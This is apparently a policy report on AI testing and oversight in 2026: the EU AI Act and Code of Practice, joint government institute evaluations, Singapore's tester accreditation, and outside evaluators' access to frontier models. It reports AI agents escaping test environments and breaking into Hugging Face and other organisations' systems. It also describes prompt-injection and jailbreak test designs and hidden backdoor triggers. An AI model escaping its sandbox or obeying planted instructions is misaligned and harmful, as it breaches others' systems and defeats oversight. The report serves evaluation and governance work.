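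National authorities have been slow too. Only eight member states had named their contact point for supervising AI by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Frontier developers have extra time only for older models. Starting in 2027, the AI Office can enforce the rules for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

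### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act itself has little detail on how to evaluate a model. Developers can find it in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote its Safety and Security chapter for developers of models with systemic risk. Developers who sign must always assess four risks:

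- CBRN: the model makes it much easier to obtain or use such weapons, or makes an attack much more harmful.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

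For each risk, a developer works out how the harm could come about, evaluates the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The evaluations must be at least state of the art and include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. Suggested methods include question sets, red-teaming, uplift studies, and tasks that stand in for classified material. Elicitation has to match what real attackers could achieve, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Developers also run lighter checks at set points during training.

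The developer then compares the results with capability thresholds, which the Code calls systemic risk tiers. Each developer sets its own tiers, but they must be measurable, and at least one must lie above what the model has reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin, partly in case its evaluators failed to bring out everything the model can do. It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. Anthropic's policy on weapons works similarly, but under the Code a regulator can also read the developer's reasoning.

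The developer sends that reasoning to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the time the model reaches the market. The report describes how the developer ran and scored each evaluation, compares the risks of the fully elicited model with those of the model with its safeguards on, and includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples are useful because they show whether a model failed a task or refused it. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it. For an American developer, that could mean leaving out the classified cyber tests.

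According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. After release, the developer must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

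Fairness has only a small place in the chapter. Samwald and colleagues list discriminatory bias, false statements and unreliable performance among the tendencies that could give rise to a systemic risk. Developers must also consider risks to non-discrimination when they look for risks beyond the four. But a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models were already biased. A developer could therefore make a respectable legal argument for leaving biased hiring out of its assessment.

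*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, so if they offer general-purpose models in the EU, they must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Most of the signatories are smaller companies, and the safety chapter matters only to the few that develop the most advanced models.

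CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signatories gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators will assume they comply with the Act if they follow the Code. But under the Code's own wording, adherence helps a developer demonstrate compliance and is not conclusive evidence of it.

### What public benchmarks leave out

A developer could not satisfy the Code with the benchmark scores that companies usually publish. To measure the gap between those benchmarks and the Code, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, sorted 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks into the Code's categories of capabilities and tendencies. They chose the benchmarks mainly from those that five large developers reported. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled the whole set. On the sample, the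 model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the questions test | Questions | Share of all questions | Average share per benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 53.7% | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% | 17.2% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 18.6% | 31.2% |
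| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.01% | 0.004% |
| Evading oversight, self-replication or automating AI research | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A question can belong to more than one category. The last column weights each benchmark equally so that the largest do not dominate. Bias falls from 29% to 17% on this measure because one benchmark, BBQ, supplies 96% of the bias questions.

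Prandi and colleagues also grouped the categories under the Code's four risks. Loss of control accounts for 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total, and even this overstates the coverage. All but 31 of them are about misalignment with human intent, and most of those 813 test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. Harmful manipulation accounts for 88%, but only because the researchers included hallucination and bias in it. Questions that test whether a model can persuade or deceive people make up 0.3%.

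Counting questions, however, is a crude way to measure coverage. More than 80% of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a general knowledge exam, where any wrong answer to a factual question can count as a hallucination. The MMLU total of 115,700 also appears to include about 100,000 practice questions that its makers supplied for training. The test whose scores developers report has about 14,000 questions.

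Dangerous capability evaluations would make up a tiny share of such a count however good they were. A cyber test with 50 attack scenarios, each taking a model hours, would add 0.03% to the total. Such tests were also mostly missing from the sample. According to the study's own survey, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported using biology tests from SecureBio, but these were not among the six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues also left out confidential evaluations by outside specialists. They argue that evidence the public cannot see does not help with public accountability.

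The study is therefore good evidence that standard benchmark scores would not show compliance with the Code, but weak evidence of how much developers test. It also suggests that outsiders can check trustworthiness testing more easily than dangerous capability testing. Anyone can rerun BBQ on a model that is on sale, but the six benchmarks contain almost no tests for loss of control that outsiders could rerun.

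### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can request information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover. The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with developers and use these powers only when discussions are not enough.

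It began using them within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

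In a more serious case, which arose from testing itself, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed during the summer that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents breached the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's gained access to three organisations. The AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked both for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Office wanted more details, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

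By 6 December the office had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the office could open them in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The Act may not cover the two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. A broad reading of the exemption would leave a large gap, because developers do much of their dangerous capability evaluation before release, with the safeguards off. The officials appear to answer that the incidents may show a failure to assess risks properly. The Code partly supports this answer, because signatories agree to assess risks during development too, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's reach.

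The AI Office also depends heavily on what developers tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, but according to an open letter described by Uuk, the most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations, and the EU needs the capacity to verify them.

The public sees less than the office does. Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive details. Since August, outsiders have therefore still relied mainly on the developers' own system cards, such as those Anthropic published in September for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

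### A hiring tool built on a frontier model

Suppose a small Dutch software company rents a frontier model and uses it to build a tool that reads CVs, scores applicants and explains each score to a recruiter. Under the Act, the company is the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer that buys the tool is its deployer.

From December 2027, the company will have to show that the tool works for the jobs it is meant for. It might collect a few thousand past applications and compare the tool's scores with the judgement of experienced recruiters. It could look for bias with the parity and perturbation tests from Singapore's starter kit, for instance by changing only the name on a CV. It could test robustness by submitting the same CV twice, or in a different layout. It should also hide an instruction in white text that tells the model to rank the applicant first, because the cybersecurity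 requirement covers inputs designed to mislead the system. The Act sets no pass mark for any of these tests, so the company has to choose and defend its own.

Some rules apply already. If the tool interviews applicants by chat, it has to tell them they are dealing with AI. The Act also bans systems that infer emotions at work, so the company cannot add a feature that scores applicants' nervousness on video.

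The model's developer must instead test whether the model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack, manipulate people or escape control. It does not have to test how the model assesses CVs. The hiring company has no duty to repeat the developer's tests, and would become responsible for the model itself only if it retrained the model heavily. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing power used for the original training.

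Information has to pass between the two companies, because the Dutch company cannot examine what it rents.

| What the developer has documented | Who is entitled to it |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks, how to build the model into a product, and the type and origin of its training data | The hiring company and the authorities |
| Methods for detecting bias in the training data | The authorities, on request |
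| Results of weapons, cyber and loss-of-control evaluations | The AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |

The middle row is the weak point. If the model learned from decades of text in which engineers are men, the developer knows best what it did about that. It must record its methods for detecting bias, but the Act does not require it to share them with the company that must answer for biased hiring decisions. That company can still measure the bias in its finished tool, but will find it harder to trace the cause. If the developer withholds information that the Act does require it to share, the company can complain to the AI Office through a dedicated channel.

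Signatories of the Code must also make it easy for companies that build on their models to report serious incidents back to them. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and a developer has 15 days to report such a breach once it learns that its model was involved. If the model caused the tool to reject older applicants unlawfully, the case could reach the AI Office through the frontier developer. This is the most direct connection between the two halves of the law, but it works only after someone has been harmed.

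The employer must also tell applicants that it is using the tool and have competent staff oversee it. A city council would also have to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before using it, though most private employers would not. The Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until January 2027.

### Joined between countries, side by side within the law

The Act covers both kinds of testing and gives them a shared vocabulary, since terms such as model, system and serious incident have one legal meaning throughout the EU. The test methods are separate because standards bodies write the rules for high-risk systems, while AI experts wrote the Code. Results don't carry over either, because the hiring company gets a description of the model but not the evaluations.

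The regulators also decide separately, though their decisions can affect each other. If the AI Office recalled the frontier model because of a cyber risk, the hiring tool would stop working. If a Dutch authority found that the tool discriminated, it could take the tool off the market, but the model would stay on sale to every other company building hiring software.

The Act goes much further in joining testing across countries. A provider assesses its hiring software once and can then sell it in all 27 member states. An AI Office decision on a frontier model also applies in all of them. This makes the EU the only case so far to reach shared decisions, the most demanding of the four degrees of joining, though it reached them separately for each kind of testing.

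The one partial exception is when the same company makes both the model and the system built on it. The AI Office then enforces the bans and transparency rules for the system as well. If OpenAI sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office, which receives OpenAI's weapons evaluations, would also check whether the tool tells applicants they are talking to AI.

Much of the separation is sensible, since a frontier developer cannot foresee every job its model will help to fill. But the EU could improve how information passes from developers to the companies that build on their models. Developers could share the results of basic bias tests on common tasks, such as ranking applicants, and identify the model version they tested. These results might not hold once a company had added its own instructions and data, so it would still have to test the finished tool, but it would know which problems to look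 for first.

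## Joint testing by the international network of government institutes

The EU can apply one decision in 27 countries because they share a law. The closest thing to interoperable frontier testing among governments without a shared law is a network of ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their institutes have published three joint tests and common guidance on evaluating models.

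The members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name describes work that governments can do together without agreeing on which risks matter most. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

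The members still differ on what the work is for. Britain's AI minister spoke of trust as the basis for progress. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, NIST (2026) wrote that the US takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The network's new name changed the joint work less than one might expect, because the exercises had been about methods from the start.

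### What the institutes tested

| Exercise | Everyday reliability and product safety | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Three benchmarks: school maths, reading comprehension and performance in 14 languages | None |
| February 2025 | 699 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, in up to ten languages | 40 cyber tasks and 13,000 prompts from a French cyber benchmark |
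| July 2025 | 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages | 119 cyber tasks, including the same 40 |

Cyberattack is the only dangerous capability in the table. No exercise tested whether a model could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, copy itself or escape control. In February 2025 the institutes took 400 prompts from only four of AILuminate's 12 hazard categories, and indiscriminate weapons was not one of the four.

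Most of the test items are French prompts, but the network published no scores from them. Nearly all the public evidence on cyber capabilities therefore comes from the 119 tasks of July 2025. These are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden string of text.

### November 2024: one model, three scores

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. On the school maths problems, the model scored 94.8% in the UK's test and 96.4% in the US's, but only 89.9% in Singapore's. The three teams exchanged code and output logs to find out why. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the teams had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their software extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. After they fixed these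 differences, the score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

On reading comprehension, the model scored 82.7 in the US institute's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the UK's. The institutes made no mistakes but prompted the model differently. The US institute asked it to reason step by step and spent more time improving its instructions, while the other two used basic instructions. If this had been a test of a dangerous capability with a threshold of 80, only the US institute would have reported that the model had crossed it.

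### February 2025: the same prompts in ten languages

For the second exercise, Singapore's institute ran the 699 prompts on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and native speakers at the institutes checked its judgements. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's, but does not specify which model had which rate.

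Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, English scored 8 to 14 points below the best other language.

The judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. In the most common kind of disagreement, a model gave a warning and then harmful help, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. Overall results in every language were within about 10 to 15 points of those in English, so this much disagreement could create or hide a gap as large as the one the institutes were trying to measure.

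A correctly translated prompt could still be a bad test. Canadian reviewers found that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016.

The UK led a separate cyber strand using Mistral Large, for which Japan and South Korea translated tasks. This time the members agreed on prompts and software in advance, which made comparing results much quicker. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns readers not to take either strand as evidence that a model is unsafe or fit for release.

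### July 2025: agents, tools and faulty tests

The third exercise tested agents with simulated tools, such as email or a file system, so an agent that agreed to commit fraud could do no real harm. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction. The rest were vague requests that the agent could easily carry out in an unsafe way.

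In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the two agents passed an average of about 46% and 23% of tasks. These rates do not isolate safety well, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. In Farsi, by contrast, agents sometimes seemed safer because they were less able to follow the hidden instruction. The Canadian testers expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

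Translators now had to deal with code as well as prompts. If they changed a person's name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail. The two judge models also did worse than the single judge in the previous exercise, disagreeing with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. In one case, both judges classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

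In the cyber strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models ten times on each task, then changed one setting at a time.

| Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Different instructions to the agent | None that was significant |
| Removing one of the agent's main tools | None that was significant |
| Doubling the limit on text processed, to 5 million tokens | Almost none |
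| More randomness in the model's output | One model did worse, the other changed little |

Seah and colleagues name Model E in their analysis as the model that did worse with the added randomness, but they name Model F in their summary. The choice of benchmark mattered more than any of these settings.

Seah and colleagues acknowledge that the finding about token limits may not apply to stronger models. One of the two models often reached its token limit by repeating itself, and a better model might use the extra tokens to solve the task. The network's later guidance refers evaluators to British research in which higher token limits raised success rates on cyber tasks.

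Faults in the test environment were a more serious problem. On the easier of the two cyber benchmarks, 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's showed signs of these faults, such as missing files or failed connections. One task required the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which ruined four of ten attempts. A capable model might have worked around most of these problems, but in a dangerous capability evaluation, faults like these make a model look safer than it is.

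### Who ran the models

Some members took part in the joint exercises without running any tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the published record of each member's role in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's staff wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Since Canada is a wealthy country, national income does not fully explain which members ran models. Adan and colleagues could not tell whether either country had wanted a larger role.

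This limits what the network can achieve beyond shared methods. An institute that has only marked answers may know a lot about a model's Kiswahili, but it has less practice in checking another institute's set-up, where most of the errors in November 2024 arose. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the work.

The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the others used cyber testing code that its institute had published. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise after that one, and the network has mainly produced documents since then.

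### What the members agreed in 2026

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, mostly about good scientific practice. They agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, report uncertainty and check results for faults. The joint exercises had shown that evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures, and the members included this too.

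UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the discussions did not settle whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to prioritise when resources are short, what to share, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test whole systems. A dangerous capability evaluator would say every evaluation needs such a theory, since the work starts from a threat, but someone comparing chatbots for a bank may not need one.

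In July, at a meeting in Seoul, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first full guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It builds on NIST's draft on benchmarks and is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It mostly covers capability tests that a computer can score. The table applies the guidance's distinctions to cyberattack.

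| Type of test | What it would ask about cyberattack | In the July guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model find or exploit a software flaw? | Yes, if scored automatically |
| Propensity | How likely is the model to attack a system without being asked? | No |
| Safeguards | Can a hostile user get past the model's refusals? | No |
| Uplift | Do people get further with the model than with an internet search? | No |

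The guidance also excludes tests that require expert judgement and tests of agents, although much of its advice applies to agents. It therefore leaves out central parts of both kinds of testing, such as whether a chatbot tends to treat women worse than men, which the members would class as propensity, and whether a model helps a novice grow a virus, which is a question of uplift. It covers the statistical and practical work that both kinds of testers need.

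The most useful advice is that evaluators should divide a benchmark's questions into three separate sets when eliciting a model's capabilities: a handful for a first look, 70% to 80% for improving prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score. Otherwise they may tailor the prompts to particular questions and overestimate the model.

With a small benchmark, this precaution is expensive. Suppose evaluators have 100 questions and keep 25 for the final score. If the model answers 15 correctly, or 60%, the standard error is:

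√(0.6 × 0.4 / 25) ≈ 0.098, or about 10 points

The 95% interval runs from about 41% to 79%, which is too wide to show whether the model has crossed a threshold of 50% or 70%. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb and say the number of questions in each set matters more.

Three members also published papers on the open questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the French advice, which is to start with the decision that a test will inform and to run light tests first. Canada's institute wrote about what to disclose, and Singapore's wrote about testing whole systems. The members plan to work on agents next.

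### The joint British and American test of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes have cooperated more closely outside the joint exercises. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes their agreement to test models together and share access to them. In July 2026 they evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which is unrelated to Singapore's Project Moonshot. They published their findings a week after the model's release and a few days before the company was due to make its weights available for download.

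In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes tested only cyber capabilities. In one benchmark, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser. In the other, they attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
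|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score on the browser flaws | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws through which the model could run any code it chose | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June, but was well behind the American models, which the institutes tested with their safeguards off. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the simulated attack. It completed 17 steps on average but, most worryingly, completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and included a deliberate route for an attacker, so the institutes concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in.

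This assessment is much closer to a dangerous capability evaluation than anything the full network has published. It names the model, covers a serious threat and compares the results with those of leading systems. Because the two governments issued it jointly, neither had to decide whether to accept the other's findings. But it sets no threshold for action and makes no recommendation about the coming release of the model's weights.

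### Singapore's two roles

Singapore's government created AI Verify and also runs a member institute of the network, so Singapore should be the most likely place for methods developed for ordinary products to reach frontier testers.

The institutes used Singapore's Moonshot toolkit in all three exercises. In the first, they compared it with Inspect, the British institute's software, to see how well the two could work together. The July guidance recommends both. It also refers evaluators to IMDA's starter kit for advice on choosing measures, deciding how many tests to run and using a model as a judge. One example concerns a hiring tool whose owner must decide whether missing a good candidate is worse than letting through a weak one.

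Methods have also moved in the other direction. Singapore's institute put the datasets from the February 2025 exercise in Moonshot's public repository, where a bank could use them to test a chatbot in Malay or Mandarin. Most of the prompts come from AILuminate and CyberSecEval, which the starter kit also draws on, so a company in Singapore can run some of the same kinds of tests as a government institute.

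The institute has also brought the toolkit's main concern into the network. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that much research focuses on models, although people experience AI's benefits and risks through complete systems. The AI Verify Foundation had already reached the same conclusion from its pilot with banks and hospitals.

The exchange so far covers refusals, judges, languages and test software. The tasks from the cyber strands, which Britain led, have not become part of the starter kit. A bank has little use for those tasks, but their absence means that Singapore's two roles have connected only the parts of testing that were already similar.

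### What members share and what they keep national

The network as a whole has reached shared test methods, one of the four degrees of joining. Members largely keep hazardous test content, thresholds and release decisions to themselves.

The case for withholding information is strongest for hazardous content, as it is with the classified American tests. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends openness about methods but "selective disclosure" of details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. Deciding what to share is hard even among allies. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argued that the two institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

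Thresholds and release decisions stay national because the members' powers and interests differ. The EU can restrict a model, while Britain's institute has no power to demand access to one. American officials say they use the network to advance US interests. The July guidance also does not explain how to interpret results, so two members could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

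These limits also affect the methods members do share. The three institutes found the cause of Singapore's low maths score by reading one another's code and transcripts, which was easy because the test was a public one of school maths. Transcripts from a secret test of attack skills would contain the material the institutes want to protect, so a similar gap might remain unexplained. The institutes could reduce this risk by first running the same model on a harmless public benchmark. Once their scores matched, each could use the same settings on its own secret tasks.

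## Accrediting testers and giving them access to models

Outsiders cannot check a secret test, so they have to decide whether to trust the tester. Testers can earn that trust through accreditation, in which another body checks that they are competent. In October 2026 Singapore accredited its first firms that test ordinary AI applications. Evaluators of frontier models have relied more on agreements with developers about what they may examine and publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both made such agreements that autumn.

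### Singapore's accreditation programme

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) in May 2026. The AI Verify Foundation runs it, drawing on a testing sandbox that had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors by May (Roy Choudhury, 2026, *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*). The programme started on 14 October with five accredited firms: PwC Singapore, Resaro, Vulcan, Knovel Engineering and AIDX Tech (AsiaOne, 2026, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*).

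The programme is for companies that sell technical testing of generative AI applications as a service. A company that sells only testing software does not qualify. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* page lists five criteria:

- **Technical competence:** the foundation checks each testing service the firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit.
- **Good standing:** the firm has a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore.
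- **Finances:** the firm can stay in business.
- **Operations:** it has the capacity to do the work.
- **Business scope:** its actual capabilities match what it advertises.

Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, and then a firm has to apply again. It covers only specific kinds of testing, so a firm could be accredited to look for data leaks but not to measure bias. It also does not guarantee that a tested AI application is safe. The foundation warns that a test covers a defined set of risks on the day it is run. If a bank's chatbot does well in March and the bank connects it to a new customer database in April, the March report does not cover the change.

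Laboratories that test food or toys usually seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard. It requires them to be impartial, have competent staff and validate their methods, which means having evidence that their tests measure what they are supposed to. They must also estimate the uncertainty of their results and, where possible, compare their results with other laboratories' results.

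AI TAP directly covers testers' competence but only partly covers their methods, because the starter kit recommends good practice while leaving each company to set its own thresholds. The published criteria do not mention independence from clients, so a consultancy could apparently help a bank build a chatbot and then test it as an accredited firm.

In older fields, accreditation also helps countries recognise each other's results, because national accreditation bodies have agreed to trust one another's checks. AI TAP does not appear to be covered by such an agreement. Singapore's national accreditation body, the Singapore Accreditation Council, has a separate programme for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI (*Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*, 2025). A report from an AI TAP firm may reassure a bank in Singapore, but a regulator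 abroad has no duty to accept it.

### Three levels of access to a frontier model

A firm testing a bank's chatbot can learn a lot by using it as a customer would, but an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities needs more. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define three levels of access, which combine access to the model, information about it, and time to evaluate it. They believe these levels match the different standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice, which asks developers to use outside evaluators.

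| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Question the model and read its reasoning, with and without safeguards | Also retrain it on chosen data and see the probability of each possible next word | Also examine and alter its internal workings |
| Information | Outline of training topics, the model's standing instructions and statements about internal tests | Also detailed descriptions of how the developer tested it | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports |
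| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates or low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Release decisions that depend on the results |

The probabilities available at AL2 can save a great deal of testing. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that evaluators who ask 1,000 times never see it is:

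0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90, or 90%

Testers with access to the model's probabilities could look up the chance of a particular word directly. This works less well for long answers, which a model can phrase in many ways.

More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. Charnock and colleagues point out that a hidden trigger planted in a model can be very hard to find from its answers, even for evaluators who have the full training data. Likewise, a few days is not enough time for evaluators to read hundreds of pages of internal reports.

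Testers have often had less than even AL1 access. Outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's 2025 model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers say they now get days instead of weeks, and that several testers may share one connection with a usage limit. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless considered developers clearly able to provide AL2.

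The access levels describe what evaluators can see, but not how much confidence a reader should have in their conclusions. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier AI developers, has proposed four AI Assurance Levels to rate that confidence. They range from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to work even if a developer tries to deceive the auditors. An evaluator could have AL3 access for a month and still provide a low level of assurance, because the evaluator cannot see what the developer does afterwards.

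### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Evaluators who see only the finished model may be too late to catch dangerous incidents. For example, AI agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught such incidents, and that evaluators should work inside the company with the same access as employees.

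Anthropic came close to this in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, although its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. The table compares three of these arrangements.

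| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What evaluators may see | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
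| What they may publish | Their risk assessments, with no company veto | Two reports on methods, conclusions and limitations | A report that leaves out models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the company may remove | Sensitive non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

OpenAI can also request delays in publication, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which describes the company's agreements with Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. Apollo's evaluators cannot publish what they learn from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, but they can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage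 of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work more than independent assessment.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish those requests and OpenAI's answers. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will also receive the unredacted report.

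OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of that, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily.

Testers can get deeper access without the public learning more. In August, Anthropic gave METR its internal risk report to review but kept the right to veto or redact the review. The company redacted nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Under the newer terms, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had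 found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

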